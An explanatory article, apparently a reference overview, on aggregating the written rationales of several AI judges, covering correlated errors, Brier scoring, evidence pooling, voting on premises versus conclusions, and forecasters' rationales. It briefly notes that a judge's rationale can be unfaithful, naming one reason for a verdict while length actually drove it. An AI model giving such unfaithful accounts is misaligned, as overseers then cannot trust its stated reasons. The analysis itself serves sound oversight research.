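# Aggregating written rationales rather than bare verdicts from multiple AI judges

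## AI judges, their verdicts and their rationales

An AI judge is a language model used to assess an output, a claim or the chance of an event. Its verdict is its conclusion, such as a choice between two answers, a yes or no, a score or a probability. Its rationale is the text it writes to justify that verdict. People who run several AI judges on the same item usually average the scores or count the votes, and discard the rationales. Researchers who work on aggregating rationales study whether the discarded text contains information an overseer needs, and whether anyone can extract it without being misled by persuasive writing.

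In the simplest case, the judge receives the item being evaluated and some context, such as a scoring guide or a reference answer, and returns its assessment. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a function. Sometimes the output is a written critique that names specific flaws, with or without a verdict.

Most judges do evaluation. Human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which count overlapping words between an answer and a reference text, cope badly with open-ended writing. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, 37 used AI judges to score or compare outputs, nine used them as one part of a larger system of AI agents, and three used them to supply the reward in training. In that last role the judge's verdict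 on a response becomes the signal from which another model learns. (A judge that writes a rationale first, and whose verdict then serves as the reward, goes by the name of generative reward model.)

Judges also review work that AI systems have done. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue from OpenAI's experience in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding systems now produce more code than humans can check thoroughly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company has a team of agents review nearly every proposed code change, and the share of changes that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. A human still decides whether to approve each change.

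In forecasting, the verdict is a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several agents search the news separately and each estimate the probability of the same event. A supervisor model then reads their work and issues a final forecast.

The forecasting case shows why people use more than one judge. Alur and colleagues found that single runs were unstable. One run misses a key article, another starts from the wrong base rate, and a third produces an outlier for no visible reason. Judges that compare two answers have more consistent biases. They tend to favour longer answers, and they favour whichever answer is in a particular position, an effect that Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, puts at up to 10–15 percentage points. Roitman recommends a common remedy, a majority vote among judges from different model families.

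### One judgment and five scores

Suppose a coding assistant has written a function that should return the median of a list of numbers. A judge with instructions to reason first and then give a score out of 10 might return the following (the example is invented):

> Reasoning: The function sorts the list and returns the element in the middle, which is right for lists of odd length. For lists of even length it returns the upper of the two middle elements instead of their average, so the list 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 3 where the answer is 2.5. The code is short and easy to read.
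>
> Score: 3

Four other judges score the same function 7, 8, 8 and 9. Numerical aggregation combines only these verdicts. The usual rules give different answers even on such a small set.

| Rule | Procedure | Result for 3, 7, 8, 8, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the scores and divide by their number | 7.0 |
| Median | Put the scores in order and take the middle one | 8 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and the lowest, average the rest | 7.7 |
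| Majority vote | Count 6 or more as a pass; the larger side wins | Pass, 4 to 1 |
| Weighted vote | As above, but each vote counts by its weight: 0.4 for the first judge, 0.15 for each of the others | Pass, 0.6 to 0.4 |

Weights usually come from a judge's track record, and they apply to averages as well. The weighted mean here is 6.0. The median and the trimmed mean limit the effect of an outlying score. In this panel, the outlier came from the judge that found the bug, and the trimmed mean removes it entirely. A reader can't tell from the five scores alone whether a 3 is careless or well founded.

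Text-based aggregation is any method in which the content of the rationales affects the combined result. The reader of the rationales may be a person, a supervisor in the forecasting sense, or a meta-judge. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a meta-judge as a judge of other judges' scores, rationales and critiques.

Written rationales cost money, though, and some judges don't produce them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial service that returns only a probability for each possible label, at 0.36% of GPT-6's fee. The service came within three points of GPT-6's accuracy when the answer could be found in the supplied text, as when checking a claim against evidence. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. GPT-6 gave no rationales either, so the gap measures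 the value of a stronger model that can reason before it answers, not the value of reading what a judge wrote.

### Independent errors and shared ones

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors in judges' scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of about 2 points, the error in the mean of n scores has a standard deviation of about 2/√n, which is about 0.9 for five judges. Voting benefits in the same way, as Condorcet showed in his jury theorem of 1785. If judges are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict is right about 84% of the time with five judges and about 90% with nine.

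If the judges' errors are correlated, with an average correlation r between any two judges, the typical error of the mean of n scores becomes 2 × √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n). At r = 0.4, the mean of five judges' scores is typically off by 1.4 points, compared with 0.9 if their errors were uncorrelated. Even with an unlimited number of judges, it would still be off by nearly 1.3. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share, such as scoring long answers one point too high.

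The same algebra gives the effective number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as k / (1 + (k − 1)r). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The judges decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were scored against the majority label from 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error patterns. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected count of less than one, and unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

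This could partly reflect the choice of items, which come from a collection built to study human disagreement. A model that disagrees with most annotators about an ambiguous sentence isn't necessarily wrong. But Kohli repeated the measurement on answer comparisons with fixed correct labels and again found about two effective votes. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on the sentence pairs only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even when the correct answers were used to set the weights.

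In another variation of that experiment, the judges reasoned step by step before answering. Their errors became more correlated (0.46, up from 0.39), and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Kohli counted only the votes and nobody read the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what a reader might have gained from it. But the result suggests that having judges write more will not by itself make them more independent.

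Stronger models still make correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right 91–93% of the time on a standard set of comparisons, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models provides more independent evidence but doesn't always improve decisions. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and had a majority accuracy of 91.5%, while the three strong judges alone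 reached 93.3%.

When AI judges' errors are correlated, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears to an overseer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate this effect for two judges that wrongly accept false claims 10% and 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the better judge's errors all fall on claims that the other also gets wrong, the figure rises to 5%, with no change in either judge's accuracy. At an error correlation of 0.3, their formula gives about 2.5%. Whenever both judges accept a false claim, there is no disagreement to alert the overseer.

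In a test of 15 models on legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote was correct on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was correct on 98.4%. The last figure overstates the panel's ability, since fifteen guessers would often include a lucky one. Still, the correct verdict was nearly always among the panel's answers, and the models' rationales might help identify it where counting votes did not.

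### The Brier score

Yes-or-no verdicts can be marked right or wrong, but probabilities need a finer measure. The standard one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

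Squaring the errors gives plain averaging a built-in advantage. Suppose two judges forecast 0.6 and 0.9 and the event happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085, but their mean forecast of 0.75 scores 0.0625. The mean forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores. The gain equals the variance of the forecasts, so averaging doesn't help when all the judges give the same number. Any method that reads rationales has to beat this mean, which is simple to compute and much harder to beat than a typical single judge.

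### What an overseer may want from a rationale

An overseer, meaning whoever has to act on the verdicts, may want four things from the text:

- a sign that the verdict is wrong;
- the location of a flaw in the thing judged;
- the basis of the verdict;
- whether two judges relied on the same evidence.

Some signs of error in a rationale can be spotted without understanding the subject. For example, a forecast whose rationale never mentions how often such events happen may deserve less trust than one whose rationale starts with that frequency. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) tests this idea on more than 55,000 forecasts with written rationales from a human forecasting tournament. Language models scored each text for sixty patterns of reasoning, and the combined scores predicted accuracy substantially better than older methods of text analysis.

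A rationale can also locate a flaw, which can be useful even when the verdict is useless. The invented judgment above points to lists of even length, and a programmer can check that in seconds, whatever they think of the score of 3. The same is true of comments on particular lines in a code review.

An overseer deciding whether to rely on a judge again needs to know the basis of its verdict. A judge may prefer the correct answer because it is correct or because it is longer, and only a preference for correctness will carry over to new cases. The overseer needs a faithful rationale, one that states what actually produced the verdict. A rationale can be unfaithful, since a model can prefer an answer for its length but justify the choice by its accuracy.

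Whether judges share evidence affects how an overseer should account for their correlated errors. Suppose two judges each give a candidate a 0.8 probability of winning an election. If both cite the same poll, the overseer has roughly one piece of evidence. If one cites the poll and the other cites fundraising figures, there may be two, and a combined forecast above 0.8 could be reasonable. Averaging the verdicts gives 0.8 in both cases. An error correlation estimated from past items describes the pair of judges in general, so the overseer would need something like a rationale to see what they relied on this time.

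### Information in the text, and accuracy in the reader

One question is whether a rationale contains information beyond the verdict. One test is to take all the judgments with the same score, such as 8, and check whether their rationales separate the right ones from the wrong ones better than chance. If a judge is as likely to write a given rationale for a wrong verdict as for a right one, that rationale is uninformative about whether the verdict is right, however well written it is.

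Even when the rationales are informative, a human or machine that reads them may be less accurate than a numerical aggregate of the same verdicts, because the reader may weigh them badly. Alur and colleagues had a language model read all the individual forecasts, weigh their merits and write its own estimate. The result was substantially less accurate than the simple mean of the forecasts, and they traced this to the model giving too much weight to outliers.

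A model that reads ten judges' rationales may beat the mean of their verdicts even if the rationales didn't help, because it has its own knowledge and sometimes its own access to a search engine. Crediting the rationales requires showing that the same model does worse when it gets only the ten verdicts.

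## What is lost when judges report only conclusions: worked examples

Someone who has a judge's score and its rationale has at least as much information about the truth as someone who has only the score. The difference has an exact size. Let Y be the truth (for example, whether a function works), S the score and T the text. Then

I(Y; S, T) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; T | S)

Each I is a mutual information, the average drop in uncertainty about Y, in bits, from learning something. The last term is the conditional mutual information, the average drop from reading the text when the score is already known. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the text has no statistical connection with the truth among judgments with the same score.

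Suppose a judge gives 8 out of 10 to a hundred functions, of which seventy work. For fifty of them, the judge traces the code on a sample input in the rationale, and 45 of those fifty work. Of the other fifty functions, 25 work. Someone who knows only the score should give each function a 0.7 chance of working, for an expected Brier score of 0.21. Someone who also knows whether the rationale includes a trace should say 0.9 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't, which lowers the expected Brier score to 0.17. The uncertainty about whether a function works falls from 0.88 to 0.73 bits, so I(Y; T | S) is about 0.15 bits.

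Having the rationales never hurts an ideal reader, who can ignore them, but a real reader may weigh them badly. For example, a reader might treat a traced input as close to proof, assigning a probability of 1.0 when there is one and 0.1 when there isn't. That reader's expected score is 0.255 (lower is better), worse than the 0.21 of a reader without the rationales.

For a panel, S is the full list of verdicts and T is the full list of rationales. The rationales can then add information when read together, even if no single rationale adds anything to its own judge's verdict.

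### Two judges at 0.8

The two judges in the earlier example each give a candidate a 0.8 chance of winning. They may have used the same poll, or one may have used a poll and the other fundraising figures. Suppose both would have said 1/2 before seeing any evidence. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, so each judge has evidence that favours a win by a factor of 4. If they used separate sources with independent errors, the factors multiply, giving odds of 16 to 1 and a pooled probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. If they used the same poll, the pooled probability stays at 0.8. With five judges at 0.8, it is still 0.8 if they all used the same poll, but about 0.999 if their sources were independent.

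Suppose two judges are equally likely to have used shared or separate evidence, and each source points to the eventual winner 80% of the time. When both judges report 0.8, the right forecast is 0.8 if they used the same poll and about 0.94 if they used independent sources. Not knowing which is true worsens the forecast less than that gap suggests. Someone who sees only the numbers does best to forecast about 0.86, which has an expected Brier score of 0.122 (lower is better), while the plain mean of 0.8 scores 0.126. A reader who learns from the rationales whether the judges used the same poll scores 0.118. But a reader who mistakes one poll for two independent sources forecasts 0.94 instead of 0.8. This raises the expected score by 0.02, which is more than reading the overlap correctly lowers it on average.

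Larger panels have more to gain from rationales. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) study extremizing, which means moving the average forecast further from the prior to allow for evidence that the experts don't share. In one case, the experts' signals are either all identical or all independent, and the person combining the forecasts doesn't know which. The average should stay where it is if the signals are identical, but move a long way if they are independent. They prove that no fixed amount of extremizing can guarantee more than 4k/(k + 1)² of the improvement over the prior that k experts' pooled evidence would allow. That is 89% for two experts, 56% for five and 33% for ten. Someone who could see whether the experts had the same evidence would get the full improvement in both cases.

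### Evidence that works only in combination

In the election example, the average is at least on the right side of 0.5. Now suppose that two judges each see one of two independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and estimate the probability that the bits differ. Whichever bit a judge sees, the other bit differs from it half the time, so both judges report 0.5. The mean is therefore always 0.5 and its Brier score is always 0.25, the same as for someone who sees neither bit. Someone who sees both bits knows the answer and scores 0.

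Here the verdicts contain no information, and each rationale alone contains none either. The two rationales together contain one bit, which is all there is to know. An analyst who checked each judge's rationales separately to see whether they distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones would conclude that the rationales were worthless.

In code review, one judge might read a function that returns a distance in metres while another reads the code that calls it, which expects feet. Neither judge sees both pieces of code, so each might reasonably report an even chance of a mismatch. If their rationales mention the units, someone who reads both can see that they don't match.

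Judges who tell each other their probabilities and revise them may still fail to combine their evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior, and whose current probabilities are common knowledge between them, must hold the same probability. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two such reasoners converge if they take turns stating and revising their probabilities, but not necessarily on the probability they would have reached by exchanging their evidence directly. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, gives a version of the two-bit example from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis in which two people can announce their beliefs truthfully forever without learning the answer, because each would say "0.5" with either bit.

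Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare. With probability 1, a single step of their procedure leads to the same result as exchanging the evidence. A slight change to the example shows why. Let the first judge's bit be 1 with probability 0.52 and the second's be 1 with probability 0.51. The first judge now reports 0.51 after seeing a 0 and 0.49 after seeing a 1. The second reports 0.52 after a 0 and 0.48 after a 1. If the reports are 0.51 and 0.48, the bits must be 0 and 1, so the event has certainly happened, although the mean of the reports is 0.495.

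So the numbers can encode the evidence, but decoding it requires exact figures and full knowledge of how each judge arrived at them. If we round the reports to one decimal place, every one of them is 0.5 again. AI judges that score out of ten are about that coarse, and nobody has a complete model of how they produce their scores, so an overseer can take little reassurance from the rarity result.

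*Rational Dialogues*, a later paper by the same two economists (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), proves that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could have come from two perfectly rational people, unless one person claims certainty and the next statement contradicts it. In one example, two people trade the figure 1/4 back and forth four times and then settle on 3/4. An outsider who sees only the numbers can't tell what evidence moved them.

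Numbers are enough under some conditions. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, call two pieces of evidence substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other. In the extreme case of two copies of one poll, the second copy is worth nothing. The random bits are complements, the opposite of substitutes. Measured by squared error, each bit is worth 0.25 to someone who has the other and nothing to someone who doesn't. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if a strong form of the substitutes condition holds and two ideal reasoners nearly agree, both are close to the estimate they would make from all the evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden use the two-bit example to prove that, without any conditions, no method of combining forecasts can guarantee anything worthwhile.

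In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give procedures that don't require ideal reasoners. Two parties exchange only predictions over several rounds and end up at least as accurate, up to a small error, as the best model in some class that uses both parties' evidence. This works if, whenever a model with all the evidence beats a constant guess, some model with only one party's evidence also beats it, even if only slightly. The two bits don't meet this condition. Collina and colleagues also prove that ideal reasoners who have reached agreement are at least as accurate as the best linear function of their pooled evidence, whatever the prior. For the two bits, that function is the constant 0.5, so the guarantee holds but ensures only the accuracy of a constant guess. Most panels of AI judges don't come near meeting these conditions anyway, because each judge reports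 once and never sees the others' reports.

### Votes on premises and votes on conclusions

A verdict often depends on several separate findings, and a vote on the verdict discards them. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) raised this problem for courts with more than one judge. The standard example is a claim for breach of contract. List and Pettit (2002) use it in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, taking it from a later article by Kornhauser and Sager. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Three human judges find as follows.

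| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the court votes on the conclusion, the defendant wins 2 to 1. If it votes on each premise and applies the law to the results, the defendant loses. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox, and List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. The conflict can be sharper with three premises. In List and Pettit's example, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. A 2 to 1 majority accepts each of the three premises, but all three workers reject the conclusion.

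Replacing majority voting with another procedure doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all judges alike and all propositions alike, and always return a complete and consistent set of collective judgments. A group therefore has to give something up, usually the majority's view of either the conclusion or a premise.

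For an overseer the practical question is which vote is right more often. Suppose that a "yes" requires two premises, that each is true half the time independently of the other, and that three independent judges are each right about each premise 70% of the time. These could be AI judges deciding whether a program is both correct and secure. The chance that a majority of the three is right about one premise is

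0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

When both premises hold, a premise-based vote reaches the right conclusion only if the majority accepts both, which happens with probability 0.784² = 0.615. In the other cases, the vote is wrong only if the majority accepts both premises. It is therefore right with probability 1 − 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.831 when one premise holds and 1 − 0.216² = 0.953 when neither does.

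In a conclusion-based vote, each judge combines its own two findings into a verdict before voting. When both premises hold, a judge votes yes with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and a majority of three votes yes with probability 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 = 0.485. When only one holds, a judge wrongly votes yes with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so a judge is right with probability 0.79 and the majority with probability 0.886. When neither holds, a judge is right with probability 0.91 and the majority with probability 0.977.

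| Premises that hold | How often | Premise-based vote right | Conclusion-based vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| One | 50% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither | 25% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| All cases | 100% | 80.7% | 80.9% |

The overall accuracies are almost equal, and they hide a large difference. When the right answer is yes, the premise-based vote finds it 61% of the time and the conclusion-based vote 49%. The conclusion-based vote makes this up by saying no more often, which is usually correct here: someone who always said no would be right 75% of the time. (A single judge from this panel would be right only 74.5% of the time.)

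The method of calculation comes from Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*. Their example is a university department voting on whether a tenure candidate is good enough at both teaching and research. They distinguish being right from being right for the right reasons, which means with no mistake about either premise. The premise-based vote is right for the right reasons 61.5% of the time whichever premises hold, and the conclusion-based vote is 48.5% of the time. The conclusion-based vote is 80.9% accurate, but about 32 points of that come from cases where no majority of the judges had both premises right, compared with 19 points for the premise-based vote. An overseer who saw only the accuracy would have no reason to suspect this.

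In their full-length paper, *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) prove that premise-based voting is always better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. It is usually, but not always, better at reaching the right answer regardless of the reasons. Conclusion-based voting does best with small panels of weak judges and when the premises seldom hold, because mistakes then most often lead to a correct no. For the panel of three judges at 70% reliability, the two methods are almost equally accurate. At 60% reliability, conclusion-based voting is more accurate, by 73.4% to 71.0%, although always answering no would beat both. At 80%, premise-based voting is more accurate, by 90.1% to 89.1%.

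Adding judges doesn't repair a conclusion-based vote. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, identifies a threshold of √0.5, or about 70.7%, for a judge's reliability on each premise. Below it, a judge recognises a true conjunction less than half the time, so a larger panel is more likely to reject it. At 70% reliability, a conclusion-based vote accepts a true conjunction 42% of the time with 101 judges and 26% with 1,001, while a premise-based vote approaches certainty as the panel grows. List warns that these results depend heavily on each judge's errors on one premise being independent of its errors on the other. If every judge gets either both premises right or both wrong, the two procedures always agree. Errors shared between AI judges would also make the premise-based vote approach certainty more slowly.

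Which vote to prefer depends on which mistake is worse. Averaged over the cases where the right answer is no, the premise-based vote gives a wrong yes 12.8% of the time and the conclusion-based vote 8.3%. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, prove that when false acceptances and false rejections have equal weight, the premise-based vote is better for every panel size and every level of competence above chance. With unequal weights, either vote can be better. If yes means "this program is safe to run", an overseer may well prefer to count conclusions, rejecting more safe programs in order to approve fewer dangerous ones. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, argue that a court's members should discuss, among other things, whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more, and then vote on which method to use.

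This example supports written rationales less than it first appears to, because an overseer who knows the premises in advance can ask every judge for a yes or no on each and combine the answers numerically. Rationales become necessary when nobody has listed the premises, or when a judge relies on one that the list omits. But then someone has to decide what counts as a premise, and the group's verdict can depend on that decision. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe a group with majorities against each of A, B, C and D, but majorities for "A or B" and for "C or D". Asked whether both "or" statements are true, the group says yes if it votes on those two statements and no if it votes on A, B, C and D separately.

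### Truthful judges and a competent reader

The gains in these examples depend on the reader combining the evidence correctly, which requires knowing the prior, how reliable each source is and how much the sources overlap. Collina and colleagues ask why two parties in the older theory would share the same perfect prior, and how they would carry out the updates in a complex setting. The same doubts apply to a person or a model reading ten rationales. Two real forecasters may share one article and differ on three others. The right answer then lies somewhere between 0.8 and 0.94, and the reader has to estimate where.

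The examples also assume that judges report their evidence truthfully, which human voters may not do. As Bovens and Rabinowicz point out, a member who opposes tenure can vote against a candidate's teaching while privately thinking it good, to block the application. Voting only on the conclusion removes that opportunity, but it also hides whether a member ignored teaching altogether. Ostrovsky proves that, for a broad class of securities, traders with money at stake eventually reveal what they know even when they act strategically, but that class excludes the two-bit case. AI judges usually have no such stake, and their rationales may not reflect their actual reasoning.

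In the two-bit example, suppose that each rationale states its judge's bit correctly with probability r, independently of the other. A reader who compares the stated bits gets the right answer with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 82% when r is 0.9 and 58% when r is 0.7. If the reader trusts the rationales completely and forecasts 0 or 1, the expected Brier score is 0.18 in the first case and 0.42 in the second, while the mean of the bare verdicts scores 0.25. Complete trust beats the mean only if r is above about 85%. A reader who knew that r was 0.7 could forecast 0.58 or 0.42 instead and score 0.244, slightly better than the mean. But the reader can't estimate r from one pair of rationales without a record of earlier rationales and how they turned out.

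## Forecasters' rationales scored against what happened

In forecasting tournaments, hundreds or thousands of people estimate the probability of the same events, and many write a few sentences explaining their estimates. The outcomes become known weeks or months later, so the tournaments provide a record of both the rationales and what happened. The forecasters are human, but like AI judges, they can give a verdict with a rationale.

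Scoring rationales against known outcomes is a cleaner test than most. Researchers who study how AI judges grade essays usually compare them with human graders, who may share the judges' bias toward long or confident writing. That bias can't affect whether a government fell by 1 June. But outcomes are noisy, since an event with a true probability of 10% still happens one time in ten. A good forecaster will therefore sometimes look wrong, and it takes thousands of forecasts to find a connection between the reasons and the results.

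One of the largest collections of forecasters' rationales comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a forecasting tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored it. Five research teams competed, and the studies below use data from the winner, the Good Judgment Project.

The first studies of such texts relied mostly on word counts and small trained models. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, used 55,099 forecasts from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, to train models to tell its best forecasters from its worst by their writing alone. The models were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and about 65% when the task covered nearly all forecasters. The best forecasters wrote longer texts, referred more to the past and made more uncertain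 statements. But among financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings, the accurate ones contained fewer uncertain statements. Zong and colleagues measured each of these forecasts against the same analyst's average, so hedging may be more common among skilled forecasters even if a given person's hedged forecasts tend to be less accurate.

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, looked in particular for comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often such events happen. Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another used a comparison class by noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The manuscript version, *Forecasting the Accuracy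 of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, describes a program that detected comparison classes from telltale words. Its scores correlated with forecasters' accuracy at .18 among 485 paid online workers and at .32 in ACE. In the last ACE season, forecasters also ticked a box if they had used a comparison class, but these self-reports correlated with accuracy at only .15, compared with .33 for the program.

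### Sixty patterns of reasoning

Language models let researchers look for habits of reasoning without relying on telltale words. Karvetski is also a joint first author of *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, whose team listed sixty patterns that theory or earlier studies had linked to forecasting. The team made predictions about most of them, for example that Statistical Reasoning would go with accuracy and Simplification Bias with inaccuracy. They registered the main hypotheses and methods before running the analysis.

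The team started with 424,764 ACE rationales and kept the first one each forecaster wrote on each yes-or-no question, if it had at least ten words. The minimum length removed much filler, such as the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times. This left 55,463 forecasts paired with rationales, on 368 questions. The median rationale had 35 words.

OpenAI's GPT-4o received each pair with the question, its resolution rules and descriptions of all sixty patterns. It scored each pattern 0 (no evidence), 1 (some evidence) or 2 (clear evidence). Scoring the whole set cost about $400. In the published example, a forecaster gives a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea will resume before 1 January 2014, because time is running out and Kim hasn't shown willingness to discuss nuclear weapons.

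The team measured accuracy for both individual forecasts and forecasters. For each forecast, they took the Brier score of the local crowd (the median of the eleven forecasts before it) and subtracted the forecast's own Brier score. If the crowd says 0.3, the forecaster says 0.1 and the event doesn't happen, the result is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, slightly better than the crowd. If the event happens, the result is 0.49 − 0.81 = −0.32. Comparing with the crowd keeps easy questions from raising everyone's score. By this measure, 43% of forecasts beat the crowd and 48% did worse. For each forecaster with at least ten suitable rationales, the team averaged standardised Brier scores over a season. People also do better on this second measure if they keep their forecasts up to date.

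The team combined the pattern scores into a single number using LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been tested. The combined score correlated at .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at .51 with the accuracy of forecasters. Older text methods reached .06 and .39 on the same data, although they combined the comparison-class program with more than a hundred other measures of vocabulary and complexity.

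A correlation of .19 means that the pattern score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy between forecasts. Much of the rest is luck, which no reader could predict from a rationale. Luck affects a season's average less, which is one reason the correlation for forecasters is higher. When the team repeated the scoring with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was lower for single forecasts (.15) and slightly higher for forecasters (.54). A more flexible statistical model raised the correlation for single forecasts from .19 to .22. Both language models are now old, and a current one might predict accuracy better from the same texts.

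Ten patterns were too rare to use. Of the other fifty, 19 received some weight in the model for single forecasts and 20 in the model for forecasters. These are the largest weights, with Statistical Reasoning added for comparison:

| Pattern | What the scorer looks for | Weight for a forecast | Weight for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | Text and probability agree on the likely outcome and the uncertainty | +0.023 | +0.046 |
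| Inevitable or Impossible | The outcome is inevitable or impossible, according to the text | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Timing | Use of the time left before the deadline | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Teaming Agree | Agreement with a teammate's point | +0.003 | +0.025 |
| Statistical Reasoning | Base rates, past data or simple statistics | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Extreme Confidence | Near-certainty about what will happen | −0.019 | 0 |
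| Confirmation Bias | Evidence for the favoured outcome only | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Simplification Bias | A complex situation reduced to one simple cause | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Forecast and Rationale Misalign | Text and probability disagree | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Inside View | No reference to past cases | 0 | −0.027 |

More than 90% of the statistically significant correlations for individual patterns had the sign the team predicted. But the weights are hard to use as advice. Extreme Confidence and Inevitable or Impossible have nearly the same meaning, yet one counts against a forecast and the other in its favour. The model may be separating unjustified certainty from justified certainty, as when a parliament can't possibly vote before the deadline. The difference could also be an accident of fitting overlapping predictors together. The same overlap may explain why Statistical Reasoning has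 almost no weight, since LASSO tends to give most of the weight for a shared signal to one pattern and leave the others near zero.

The pattern score identifies bad forecasts much better than good ones. The team sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. Average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. When forecasters were compared instead of individual forecasts, the largest gain was again at the bottom, but accuracy kept rising through the higher groups. A single rationale can therefore suggest that a forecast is probably poor, but is little help in choosing between two decent ones.

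The team compared the pattern score with indicators an overseer might already have, across successive seasons. For single forecasts, the pattern score correlated with accuracy at .16 on average, slightly higher than the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season and the typical size of the forecaster's updates, both at .13. For forecasters, past accuracy had by far the highest correlation, at .70. The pattern score reached .55, about the same as update size (.57) and the number of forecasts per question (.52), neither of which requires reading the rationales. The pattern score's practical advantage is that it can be computed for a newcomer with no track record, using weights fitted on other people.

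### Choosing whose forecasts to combine

An overseer with thirty forecasts needs a single number, so the team tested whether the scores could improve a combined forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question, provided that all thirty arrived within two weeks of its opening, and combined them by the mean or the median. Then they ranked the thirty by some indicator, kept the top twenty or the top ten, and combined only those. The indicators were:

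- the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season;
- the forecaster's pattern score, from rationales averaged over the season;
- the pattern score of the single rationale;
- two corresponding scores from the older text methods;
- the rationale's word count.

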